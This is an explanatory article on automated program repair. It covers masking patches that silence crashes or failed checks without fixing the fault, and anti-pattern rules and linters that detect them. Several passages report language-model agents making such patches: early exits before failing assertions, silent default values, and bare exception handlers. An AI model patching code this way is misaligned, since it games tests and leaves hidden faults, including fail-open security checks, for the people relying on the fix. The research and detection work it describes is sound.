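# Detecting patches that hide errors: anti-pattern rules, patch-correctness classifiers and tests

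## What is a masking patch, and why do tests accept it?

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. Most repair tools propose a patch, which is an edit to the source code, and run the project's tests on the edited program. They accept the patch if every test passes and propose another if any test fails. The tests serve as a specification because very few projects have a complete written description of what their code should do.

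GenProg, one of the earliest tools of this kind, starts from a C program with at least one failing test. It inserts a statement copied from elsewhere in the program, replaces a statement with a copied one, or deletes a statement, and it scores each variant by how many tests pass. Language-model agents, which now write most automated fixes, run the same loop with more freedom. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. An agent receives a bug description and a copy of the repository, then edits files and runs commands until it declares the job done or uses up its budget, and an automated oracle grades the result. An oracle is whatever decides if a program's behaviour is right, such as an assertion in a test, a crash detector, a reference version of the program or a person. For security bugs, the oracle is often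 a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. If the PoC no longer causes a crash and the old tests still pass, the patch counts as a success.

A patch is plausible if it passes all the tests used to accept it. Some plausible patches are correct, meaning the program now does what it should on every input. The rest are overfitting patches, which are wrong on behaviour that the accepting tests do not cover, either because no test runs it or because no test checks the result. The term "overfitting" goes back to Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015). In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, they objected to evaluations that used the same tests to build patches and to judge them.

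A masking patch is a kind of overfitting patch that removes the visible sign of a fault (a crash, an error, a failed check) but leaves the fault in place. Other overfitting patches are wrong guesses that hide nothing. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example in which the right condition is "x is between 0 and 8", but a tool with only four tests to satisfy may produce "x is between 0 and 10". All overfitting patches are also plausible. Most other work calls a patch plausible if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct, but *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) reserves the term for patches that pass the tests and are wrong.

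### A permission check and five ways to stop it crashing

The function below decides whether a user may edit a document. It refuses anyone whose access has expired and otherwise lets editors in.

```python
def may_edit(record):
    if record["expires"] < today():
        return False
    return record["role"] == "editor"
```

A record with no expiry date is malformed. Looking up the missing field raises an exception, and the program crashes. Suppose the project's policy is to refuse anyone with a malformed record. The real fix adds that case:

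```python
# real fix
def may_edit(record):
    if "expires" not in record:
        return False
    if record["expires"] < today():
        return False
    return record["role"] == "editor"
```

Here are four masking patches for the same crash.

```python
# deleted check
def may_edit(record):
    return record["role"] == "editor"

# unconditional return
def may_edit(record):
    return False
    if record["expires"] < today():
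        return False
    return record["role"] == "editor"

# swallowed exception
def may_edit(record):
    try:
        if record["expires"] < today():
            return False
    except KeyError:
        pass
    return record["role"] == "editor"

# substituted default value
def may_edit(record):
    if record.get("expires", date.max) < today():
        return False
    return record["role"] == "editor"
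```

And here is the test that somebody wrote when the crash came in:

```python
def test_record_without_expiry():
    may_edit({"role": "editor"})
```

The original function raises an exception on this record, so the test fails. All five edited versions return an answer without an exception, so all five pass. Their answers differ:

| Version | Editor, no expiry date | Editor, access expired | Editor, access current | Fails open? |
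|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | refused | refused | allowed | no |
| Deleted check | allowed | allowed | allowed | yes |
| Unconditional return | refused | refused | refused | no |
| Swallowed exception | allowed | refused | allowed | yes |
| Substituted default | allowed | refused | allowed | yes |

A program fails open when it allows an action even though the check that should guard it fails or errors. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general form, in which a product meets an error and falls back to a less secure state. Three of the four masking patches do this. The fourth, the unconditional return, fails closed and locks everybody out. That is also bad, but users will report it quickly, whereas people who are wrongly let in won't file a bug report.

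The swallowed exception and the substituted default behave identically on every record, although the edits look nothing alike. A rule against empty exception handlers would catch the swallowed exception but miss the substituted default.

Yu and colleagues sort overfitting patches by where they go wrong, and the patches in the example cover all of their categories. In incomplete fixing, a patch repairs some of the inputs that the fault affected and leaves others wrong. The swallowed exception and the substituted default both do this, since a reader with no expiry date is now correctly refused but an editor with no expiry date gets the wrong answer. In regression introduction, a patch breaks inputs that used to work. The unconditional return has only this problem, because it handles every malformed record correctly but shuts out every current editor. The deleted check has both problems, because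 it lets in editors with malformed records and also lets in editors whose access has expired, whom the original function turned away.

Recent studies of language models report most of these edits under other names. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, lists early returns that bypass a failing assertion, and "silent errors", where the patch sets a variable to a valid value when the code should have returned an error code. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) gives an example from the LLVM compiler in which an agent running DeepSeek V3.2 inserted an early exit just before the failing assertion. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) describes model-written patches that keep the faulty logic, catch its exceptions and return a default. The paper argues that models avoid deleting code even when deletion is the right fix.

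Masking patches can also take forms other than these four edits. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) includes among its "symptom fixes" a patch that never frees an object, which keeps the memory error from appearing but leaves the confusion over the object's ownership unresolved. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) has a model write bad patches on purpose to strengthen tests, and one of its recipes is to suppress the signal the test relies on without changing the computation. The measured rate at which models do this unprompted depends heavily on the check used. With the strongest model that Le and colleagues tried, about a third of the patches that stopped the PoC failed a test the developers had added with their own fix.

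### Weak oracles and missing coverage

The test in the example has two defects. One is a weak oracle, because the test ignores the function's return value and can detect only a crash. Changing the last line to `assert may_edit({"role": "editor"}) is False` fixes this defect, and the test then rejects the patches that delete the check, swallow the exception or substitute a default.

The unconditional return still passes, because refusal is the right answer for that record. No assertion about malformed records, however strict, will catch it. That takes another test, in which an editor with current access gets in. Until someone writes it, no test in the suite exercises the behaviour that the patch removed.

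Tan and colleagues name the same two causes for the bad patches they inspected, which they later turned into seven rules against particular edits. The standard example of a weak oracle is a test that checks only a program's exit status, the number it returns to the operating system when it finishes. Zero conventionally means success, and a patch can make the program return zero without fixing anything. For example, one GenProg patch they reproduce deletes the exit call from a function that prints a message saying an image file is not in the expected format and then exits with an error status.

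Coverage figures do not reveal a weak oracle. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that a test can execute a changed line without checking the behaviour the line affects. They also warn that an agent that writes its own tests during a repair may base both the tests and a bad patch on the same misreading of the bug report.

### What the early repair tools had been accepting

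The clearest evidence that both causes matter in practice comes from *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015). It re-examines the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which searches in a fixed order). GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi and colleagues applied the patches, ran the programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

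At this first step, 304 of GenProg's 414 patches gave a wrong output on at least one input from the suite that had accepted them. The suites accepted these patches because their oracles were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit status, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted were wrong on the tests' own inputs. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch that made the interpreter crash could count as a pass.

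Gaps in test coverage explain much of the rest. Qi and colleagues describe a recurring situation in which a faulty check fires wrongly in one test, and no test requires it to fire when it should. A patch that removes the check therefore passes the whole suite. In one defect in libtiff, a widely used library, the faulty check guarded against integer overflow. As in the permission example, the generated patches deleted the check, which brought back a known vulnerability that let remote attackers run arbitrary code.

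Qi and colleagues then examined what the surviving patches did to the program. Many looked complicated, but in context nearly all had the same effect as a single deletion. They count inserting one `return` or `exit` statement as a deletion.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
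| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 27 | 3 |

(RSRepair's developers had tried only 24 of the 105 defects, so its last two figures are not comparable with the others.)

If the tools were in effect deleting code, a tool that did only that should do as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali. It can only force a branch by setting an `if` condition to true or false, insert a `return`, or remove a statement. It tries these edits on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the defect and accepts a patch that gives correct outputs on the whole test suite. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, matching AE and beating GenProg. It had fewer than 1,700 candidates to search per defect, compared with tens of thousands for the older tools.

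Kali's score reflects the weakness of the tests more than any ability to repair programs. If 27 edits that only remove functionality can pass, then passing is weak evidence that a repair is correct. The same tests may still work well enough for human programmers, who know what the program is for and aren't looking for the easiest way to make a test pass. Qi and colleagues also checked whether better tests would help GenProg find correct patches. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger suite filtered out wrong patches, but GenProg could reach few correct ones to begin with.

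These figures describe one benchmark and one generation of tools, and 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality. But later work supports the general finding. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a measurement on two other sets of C programs in which 73% to 81% of generated patches overfitted. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020), Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues ran a Java version of Kali on failed builds from open-source projects and found that removing code was often not enough to fix the bug. They found that such patches can still be useful as hints, because when deleting code makes a failing build pass, the test itself is sometimes out of date or unreliable.

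### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

Because masking patches pass the tests, catching them requires another filter. Any filter can miss a masking patch or reject a correct one, which is called a false rejection. The detection rate is the share of incorrect patches that a method rejects. It doesn't account for false rejections, so a filter that rejected every patch would have a perfect detection rate.

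The permission example shows how easily reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A rule against inserting `return` statements would reject the unconditional return, but it would also reject the real fix, which inserts one. A ban on deletions could also reject correct patches. One of the few defects that GenProg, RSRepair, AE and Kali all repaired correctly was in a PHP string comparison function. Ginelli and colleagues note that the developers fixed it by removing an `if` statement. Kali's patch disabled the same statement by making its condition always false, which is correct here even though it looks harmful.

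Tests can also reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the tests of a popular benchmark, had to check its new tests for any that required details of the reference fix (the patch the developers wrote), such as the exact wording of an error message. A correct patch with different wording would fail such a test. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding a test that every patch must pass can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. Depending on the test, the patches it removes may be incorrect or correct.

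Accepting a bad patch and rejecting a correct one are not equally harmful. Le and colleagues regard a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of the feature as worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance while the vulnerability remains. Rejecting a correct patch still matters because there are so few of them. GenProg produced correct patches for only two of 105 defects, so a filter that wrongly rejected the patches for one of those defects would have halved its useful output.

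## How do anti-pattern rules reject masking edits?

An anti-pattern rule forbids a kind of edit in a repair, even if the edited program passes its tests. Checking a rule means inspecting the edit without running the program. Tan and colleagues proposed the first set of such rules in 2016, a year after experiments with Kali had shown how easily patches that delete code can pass tests.

Tan and colleagues began with patches from two tools, GenProg and SPR. SPR, which Long and Rinard built in 2015, fills in a fixed set of edit templates, many of which add or change a condition. They report that on GenProg's benchmark, 50 of 53 GenProg patches and 28 of 40 SPR patches passed the tests but were wrong. They inspected these patches by hand, along with the correct ones and the developers' own fixes, to learn why each bad patch had passed the tests and whether the bad patches shared visible features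 that correct patches lacked.

The inspection produced 14 features. Among GenProg's incorrect patches, the most common were deleting an `if` statement (28%) and deleting error-reporting code (14%). Among SPR's, they were inserting a condition that is always false (39%) and deleting a loop (21%). Correct patches had none of the 14, except those for one PHP bug and one Python bug. The paper's percentages for GenProg add up to only 76%, so roughly a quarter of GenProg's incorrect patches can't have had any of the features, although Tan and colleagues state that every incorrect patch had at least one. They then merged the 14 features into seven rules.

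### The seven rules

Several of the rules refer to a control-flow graph, which maps the orders in which a function's statements can run. Each node is a group of statements that always run one after another, and each arrow leads to a node that can run next. An `if` ends its node and gives it two outgoing arrows. An exit node is one where execution leaves the function. In the original permission function, the expiry test is one node, and the two `return` statements are exit nodes.

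In the examples below, a minus sign marks a line the patch removes and a plus sign marks a line it adds. All the examples except the loop are shortened versions of real GenProg or SPR patches.

The rule on exit nodes forbids deleting a `return`, an exit call, an assertion or a call to any function with "error" in its name. It targets weak oracles, such as tests that check only the exit status. *Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that such patches probably hide the error instead of fixing it. In findutils, a set of file-search programs, GenProg responded to a crash by deleting the only `return` in a function that had nothing to do with it:

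```diff
 static boolean parse_noop(...) {
     (void) entry;
-    return parse_true(get_noop(), argv, arg_ptr);
 }
```

Three rules deal with code that looks redundant only because no test needs it. One forbids deleting a control statement, meaning an `if`, a `switch` or a loop. This GenProg patch for PHP removes the code that checks whether a function call succeeded:

```diff
 call_result = call_user_function_ex(...);
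-if (call_result == SUCCESS && retval != NULL) {
-    ...
-} else if (call_result == FAILURE) {
-    php_error_docref(...);
-}
```

Another forbids deleting the only statement in a node. In libtiff, GenProg emptied the block that records a failure:

```diff
 fail: {
-    ret = 1;
 }
```

It is also forbidden to delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` uses. Such a patch can disable a check without touching it. Here the `if` survives, but the variable no longer holds the result that the check is meant to examine:

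```diff
-tmp = EstimateStripByteCounts(tif, dir, dircount) < 0;
 if (tmp != 0)
     goto bad;
```

The last of the deletion rules protects loop counters. Without its update, a loop may never end, and a test that only watches for an error within a time limit may count that as a pass:

```diff
 while (i < n) {
     total += price[i];
-    i++;
 }
```

The two remaining rules concern insertions. A patch may not insert a `return` or a `goto` unless it comes after the last statement in its node. The crudest patch of this kind recognises the failing test's input and returns the expected answer. SPR produced a subtler one for PHP, which leaves the function just before it would report an error:

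```diff
+if (type != 0)
+    return;
 zend_error(..., "Uninitialized string offset", ...);
```

Finally, a patch may not insert a trivial condition, which is one that always has the same truth value. It may be a constant such as `1`, a formula such as `x || y || !y`, or an expression that static analysis (examining the code without running it) shows can have only one value. In the web server lighttpd, SPR disabled a branch this way:

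```diff
-if (fmap[j].key != ...)
+if (fmap[j].key != ... && !(1))
     continue;
```

SPR systematically tends to write such conditions. Liu (2016) explains why in *Anti-Patterns for Automatic Program Repairs*, a master's thesis written at the same time as the work of Tan and colleagues. If a block runs in the failing tests and never in the passing ones, SPR infers that running it causes the failure, and the simplest way to keep the block from running is a condition that is always false.

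These rules reject two of the four masking patches for the permission check. The patch that deletes the check breaks the rule on control statements, and the patch that adds an unconditional return breaks the rule on early exits. The early-exit rule also rejects the real fix. The patch that swallows the exception and the patch that substitutes a default value break no rule, because the rules do not cover exception handlers or default values.

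### Filtering before the tests run

Tan and colleagues apply the rules during the search, after the tool generates a candidate and before it tests it. For a deletion, the tool rejects the candidate if the deleted statement is alone in its node, or if it is an exit or a control statement. For a deleted assignment, the tool checks whether a later `if` uses the variable or whether the variable helps decide when a loop ends. For an insertion, the tool rejects any exit statement that is not the last in its node. It compiles and tests the remaining candidates. The published procedure has no branch for replacing one statement with another, so a tool that makes replacements could still overwrite a check with something harmless.

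SPR needs a separate step to filter out trivial conditions because it starts with a placeholder instead of an actual condition. It works out which sequence of true and false values would make the tests pass, then looks for an expression that produces those values. The modified tool checks the resulting conditions and discards trivial ones before it runs the full test suite.

Two of the rules can never be exact. Ghanbari (2019), in *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*, points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a condition is always true, or whether a statement in a loop makes the loop end. Tan and colleagues therefore use approximations. Their loop rule, for example, rejects any patch that deletes an assignment inside a loop to a variable in the loop's end condition. Apart from those two checks, Ghanbari says, applying the rules is basically string matching.

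Checking a patch against anti-pattern rules is much faster than running the tests. To test a candidate, a tool has to recompile the program and run its test suite, which contains about 7,000 tests for each PHP bug in Liu's thesis. Liu considered applying the filter after the tests instead of before. It would have rejected the same patches, but only after the tool had compiled and tested them.

Filtering inside the search has another benefit. These tools usually stop at the first patch that passes, so if a rule removes a bad one, the search continues and may reach a correct one. This happened with the PHP early return shown above. With the rules on, SPR went past it and found the correct patch, which Liu also prints:

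```diff
+if (!(type == 3))
     zend_error(..., "Uninitialized string offset", ...);
```

This version skips only the error message. The function still sets its result to an empty string, a step that the early return also skipped.

### What the 2016 experiments found

Tan and colleagues compared each tool with and without the rules on at least 86 bugs in 12 C programs. Forty-nine of the bugs came from CoREBench, a collection of errors in four widely used utilities, and at least 37 came from GenProg's benchmark. They used a fixed-order version of GenProg's search to avoid random variation. They counted a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developers' fix, so they may have marked some correct patches as wrong.

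On the CoREBench bugs, SPR could return several patches for one bug, and the rules reduced its total output from 87 patches to 54. Neither tool produced a correct patch for any of these bugs, so all 87 patches were incorrect and the rules detected 38% of them. The false rejection rate can't be measured on these bugs because there were no correct patches to reject.

The results look weaker still when each bug counts once, with the best patch that the tool produced for it:

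| Best patch for each bug | GenProg | GenProg with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |
| No patch | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The table covers the bugs for which the unmodified tool found a patch.)

The number of incorrect patches fell only from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. When a rule blocked one bad patch, the tool usually found another that broke no rule. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis by Long and Rinard in which incorrect plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude in the search space of SPR and a related tool. In five cases the modified tool ran out of candidates and returned no patch. Tan and colleagues report that this was the right result because no valid repair existed in those cases.

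GenProg lost one correct patch, for a PHP bug whose true fix deletes an `if` statement. The rule on control statements forbids that deletion, so GenProg returned an incorrect patch instead. SPR gained one correct patch, the PHP repair described above.

The gain in speed was clearer. The rules removed an average of 40% of GenProg's candidate patches and 28% of SPR's. On bugs where a tool found the same patch with and without the rules, the rules made GenProg 1.42 times as fast and SPR 1.69 times as fast. For one PHP bug that GenProg repaired correctly, the repair time fell from 20.6 hours to 13.7.

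Tan and colleagues argue that the rules are useful mainly because they give developers better hints, and do not present them as a test of correctness. GenProg produced different patches with and without the rules for 50 bugs. With the rules, the patch changed the same line as the developers' fix for 15 of these bugs, compared with 1 without them. For another 19, the patch produced with the rules removed less functionality than the one produced without them.

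Tan and colleagues' leading example shows the limits of the anti-pattern rules. In the findutils crash, the program reads past the end of its list of arguments. The developers fixed it by moving the line that advances to the next argument. With the rules on, GenProg deleted the statement that crashed instead of an unrelated `return`. Tan and colleagues prefer this patch because it points to the right line, and a developer would probably find it more useful. But it still masks the error. The crash disappears, the program no longer computes the value the statement was meant to compute, and no rule forbids the edit.

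The false rejection figures also deserve caution. Tan and colleagues derived the rules from patches for GenProg's benchmark, looking for features that correct patches did not have, and then tested them partly on the same benchmark. They argue that they had inspected only one patch per bug, while the search space for a bug can hold thousands of plausible patches. This defends the detection figures reasonably well, but it works less well for false rejections, because all the correct patches in the experiment came from GenProg's benchmark and none came from CoREBench, the independent part.

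### Is it enough to ban deletion?

Five of the seven rules forbid deletions, so Tan and colleagues tested whether banning all deletions would work as well. They built a version of GenProg that could not delete anything and ran it on the CoREBench bugs. It produced the same patch as the version with the rules on 12 bugs. On the other bugs, the version with the rules changed the same line as the developers in 7 cases, while the version without deletion never did.

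In 5 cases, the version that could not delete code removed more functionality. It sometimes inserted an early `return`, which skipped many lines without deleting any. Banning one kind of edit can lead a search to another with the same effect, which is why the rules also cover early exits and trivial conditions.

### Liu's rules for SPR

Liu designed four patterns for SPR alone, and only two of them resemble rules in the other set. Those two reject conditions that are always true or always false, and they reject added `return` statements that skip functionality.

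One rule in Liu's filter rejects a comparison with a number that is not defined anywhere in the patched file or its header files. In a FreeBASIC compiler bug, for example, SPR added the test `dst->len == 7` to a condition because the length happened to be 7 whenever the failing test needed the block to run, but 7 has no meaning in that code. This rule catches incorrect patches that pass the tests by accident, which do not necessarily mask errors.

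The other pattern reorders similar patches, without rejecting any, so that those using a variable already in the condition come first. In one libtiff bug, the correct patch excluded the case `td_nstrips == 2` from a condition that already tested `td_nstrips`, while a wrong patch added an unrelated variable.

Liu's evaluation measures how many wrong patches a reviewer would see before the correct one. For one libtiff bug, SPR produced 239 patches and the correct one was number 210. Liu chose the nine bugs in GenProg's benchmark for which SPR could find a correct patch but did not find it first. Across these bugs, 399 overfitting patches came before the correct ones, and the four patterns reduced the number to 300. Of the 99 patches no longer ahead of a correct one, the patterns rejected 86 outright and ranked the other 13 after the correct one.

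The thesis gives the saving as 44.7%, although 99 out of 399 is about 25%. The higher figure is an average of the savings for each bug, so a bug that went from 14 wrong patches to none counts as much as one that went from 101 to 97. It also includes a Python bug whose correct patch the filter rejected. The developers had stopped accepting two-digit years by deleting the `if` block that handled them, and SPR's equivalent patch made the block's condition always false. Liu sets this case aside as a change of functionality rather than a bug, but a reviewer would still have had no correct patch left to find. Excluding this bug lowers the average to 42%.

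SPR ran 1.34 times as fast on average with Liu's patterns, but it was slower on two PHP bugs. On one of them, its running time rose from just under two hours to almost four. Few of the candidate patches for those bugs matched a pattern, so the checks added work and saved little testing.

Liu also objects to Tan and colleagues' early-exit rule, describing it in the thesis as one that also covers `break` and would therefore reject SPR's correct patch for another PHP bug, which adds a conditional `break`. The published rule names only `return` and `goto`, and SPR lost no correct patches in the published results. Liu describes six rules rather than the published seven, so the criticism may concern an earlier draft.

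### Do the rules carry over to Java?

*Anti-patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* (Wu, 2020) tested whether the same bad edits also appear in Java. Among incorrect patches from three tools, the kinds of bad edits depended on how each tool worked. LSRepair, which looks for replacement code at the level of whole methods, deleted an `if` statement in 65% of its 484 patches and a loop in 20%. CapGen, which makes much smaller edits, never did either, but about 12% of its 219 patches contained a trivial condition. A patch from the third tool, SimFix, changed a loop's bound from `k < 4` to `k < 0`, so the loop never runs because `k` starts at zero.

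Wu then added three of the rules, covering control statements, early exits and trivial conditions, to jGenProg2, a Java version of GenProg. On 14 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, the number of plausible patches fell from 67 to 29, and the average repair time fell by 22.6%. That is a larger reduction than in the C experiments, and Wu attributes it to the large number of control-statement deletions and early exits that jGenProg2 tries. The effect varied widely by bug. One bug went from 16 plausible patches to none, several did not change, and one rose from 5 to 6 as the search moved on to other candidates. The rules kept the only correct patch in the experiment, but a single patch provides almost no evidence about how often they reject correct ones.

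Larger collections of Java patches allow a better estimate. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) checked all seven rules by hand against 139 patches from earlier tools. *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2020) did the same with 902 patches from 21 tools. *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 1,988 patches from PraPR, which makes small edits to compiled Java code. PraPR tries every candidate in its search space, while most tools stop at the first patch that passes the tests.

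| Study | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* | 27 of 110 (25%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 219 of 654 (33%) | 37 of 248 (15%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 361 of 1,905 (19%) | 28 of 83 (34%) |

The rules never caught more than a third of the incorrect patches. On PraPR's patches they did worse than chance, rejecting a larger share of the correct patches than of the incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues also drew samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches from PraPR and 21 other tools. The rules rejected 56 of 271 correct patches in these samples and, on average, 41 of 271 incorrect ones.

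Yang and colleagues describe a correct patch that the rules rejected. It replaces part of a condition with `false`, which looks like a crude way to disable a check but has the same effect as the developers' fix. They also describe an incorrect patch that changes `calculateBottomInset(h)` to `h`. The rules missed it because the patch removes a calculation from within an expression, and the deletion rules apply only to whole statements.

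The poor result may be partly due to how Yang and colleagues applied the rules. They matched the rules to PraPR's edit types and rejected every patch of a matching type, which is coarser than examining each patch in context. On the older version of Defects4J, this lost 10 of PraPR's 47 correct patches, or 21%. When Ghanbari applied the rules to PraPR on the same version, they rejected at most 9.3% of the correct patches, and the number of bugs for which PraPR ranked a correct patch first rose by up to 27.8%. For SimFix and CapGen, the rules only did harm, rejecting three correct SimFix patches and one correct CapGen patch. Ghanbari concludes that the rules are too coarse, because many unrelated patches match the same rule, and suggests learning finer ones from data. A first attempt at learning such rules reached a precision of 57%.

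### Rules for tools that delete, and models that add

All of these measurements come from 2022 or earlier and concern tools that search through small edits. Language models make different mistakes. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, on 69 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In each task, deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' patch. About a third of the models' patches that passed the original tests still contained code that the developers had removed as part of the fix.

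A rule against deletion can't catch a patch that fails to delete code it should have removed. On tasks like these it could even reject correct patches, because the code that developers removed was often a condition or another control statement, which the rules protect. The rules on early exits and trivial conditions suit model-written patches better. For instance, the early-exit rule would apply to the exit that an agent inserted just before a failing assertion in LLVM. But adding a check that ends in `return` is also a very common way to fix a bug properly, and the rule can't distinguish such a fix from a masking edit based on the edit alone.

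## Do edit rules catch swallowed exceptions and false success values?

Tan and colleagues wrote their seven rules for C, which has no exceptions, so the rules don't cover exception handlers. In Python, Java and JavaScript, a handler is an easy place to hide a fault, partly because tests rarely run it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured whether projects' tests ran the lines that coding agents added. In Python, the tests missed 81.0% of the added lines in try and catch blocks, compared with 62.5% of added `if` lines. In Java, they missed 86.0% of the added try and catch lines, but there were only 43 such lines.

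### Six edits to the permission check

The permission function from the opening example crashes on a record with no expiry date. Consider six edits that stop the crash. One deletes the expiry check, one puts `return True` on the first line, and one is the real fix, a guard that returns `False` when the field is missing. The other three look like this:

```python
# always-true condition
def may_edit(record):
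    if True or record["expires"] < today():
        return False
    return record["role"] == "editor"

# handler that passes
def may_edit(record):
    try:
        if record["expires"] < today():
            return False
        return record["role"] == "editor"
    except Exception:
        pass

# handler that returns True
def may_edit(record):
    try:
        if record["expires"] < today():
            return False
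        return record["role"] == "editor"
    except Exception:
        return True
```

The constant has to come first in the always-true condition because Python evaluates conditions from left to right. With `or True` at the end, the function would still crash at the lookup.

| Edit | Editor with no expiry date | Verdict of the seven rules | Rule involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | allowed | reject | control statements |
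| `return True` at the top | allowed | reject | early exits |
| Always-true condition | refused | reject | trivial conditions |
| Handler that passes | refused, by accident | undecided | possibly the deletion rules |
| Handler that returns `True` | allowed | undecided | possibly early exits or the deletion rules |
| Legitimate guard | refused | reject | early exits |

Deleting the check also breaks the rules on exit nodes and single statements, because the deleted block contains a `return` that is the only statement in its node. The rules on loop counters and on variables that a later `if` uses don't apply, because the function has no loops or assignments. The always-true condition resembles the one in a lighttpd patch, where SPR added `|| (1)` to a test of a list's size, which had the same effect as deleting the test.

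Tan and colleagues' procedure doesn't settle whether the two handlers break the rules, because it covers only deletions and insertions, and wrapping existing code is neither. If a tool treats the wrapper as one inserted `try`, nothing has been deleted and the deletion rules don't apply. If it uses a line-by-line diff, the `if` and both `return` statements are listed as deleted and added again, because Python marks blocks by indentation and moving the body into a `try` changes every line of it. The deletion rules would then reject the patch, but they would also reject any harmless edit that indents the same lines.

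It is unclear from the early-exit rule's definition, which was written for C, whether the rule exempts the handler that returns `True`. The rule exempts a `return` that comes after the last statement in its node, but the new `return` is alone in a node that exists only because of the handler.

The legitimate guard also puts a `return` alone in a new node, and the rule would reject it. It has the same form as SPR's early return for PHP, `if (type != 0) return;`, which Tan and colleagues give as an example of a patch the rule rejects. (Their printed procedure checks only the type of the inserted statement, which is an `if`, so a literal implementation would let both through.) The rule depends on where the exit is, not on the condition that leads to it or the value it returns. A guard that returned `True` for a missing expiry date would get the same result as the real fix, although it would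 let in everyone with a malformed record.

### Rules aimed at exception handlers

Linters are programs that look for suspicious patterns in source code without running it, and most have rules about exceptions. A bare handler, `except:` in Python, catches everything, including the signal that a user has pressed Ctrl-C to stop the program. An over-broad handler, such as `except Exception:`, catches nearly every error, expected or not. Pylint, a Python linter, has a separate warning for each, and gives neither if the handler raises the exception again. Some linters also warn about empty handlers, which catch an exception and do nothing. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, warns about handlers that contain only `pass`. ESLint, a JavaScript linter, reports an empty `catch` block unless it contains a comment, so a patch can avoid the warning by adding the comment "ignore".

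Pylint would warn about both handlers above, while Bandit would warn only about the one that uses `pass`. At their default settings, neither tool would warn about the swallowed exception in the opening example. That patch catches only `KeyError`, which is too specific to trigger Pylint's warning, and Bandit by default skips handlers that name a specific exception.

This is backwards for the permission check. The broad handler contains only `pass`, so the function returns `None`, which a caller will normally treat as a refusal. The narrow handler wraps only the expiry test, so execution continues to the role test and the editor is granted access. The breadth of a handler matters less here than what the program does next. The broad handler still deserves a warning, since it would also hide a record with no role or a failure in `today()`.

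Handlers that return success are harder to catch with a general rule, because the value that means success depends on the function. `True` grants access in `may_edit`, but in a function called `is_expired` it would deny access. One workable test is whether the handler returns the same value as the normal path. In an example from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a function tries to save some data and returns a status of "ok". If saving fails, the handler logs a warning and also returns "ok", so the caller can't tell that the save failed. This test doesn't help with `may_edit`, because its normal path can return either `True` or `False`.

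None of these rules can catch the Linux kernel patches that silently set a valid value, because those patches, like the substituted default, contain no handler.

A warning also doesn't show what the handler should do instead, which often depends on code elsewhere in the project. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception in the WordPress app for Android that starts several calls below the code that has to handle it. The paper's tool gives a language model the chain of calls, the exceptions each library function is known to cause, and similar handlers from other projects. A line-level rule has none of this information. The tool predicted the intent of the handling correctly in 60.1% of cases, compared with 48.0% for the best existing method. These tests used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so newer models may do better.

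### How often the rules fire on agents' code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran Pylint, ESLint and the security scanner Semgrep on 302,579 commits that carried an explicit mark of an AI coding tool. Broad exception handling was the most common problem the commits introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the issues in Python. In one case, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a metadata file in a bare `except: pass`, and the project fixed it within hours. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported issues of all kinds by hand and found that about one in seven were false positives.

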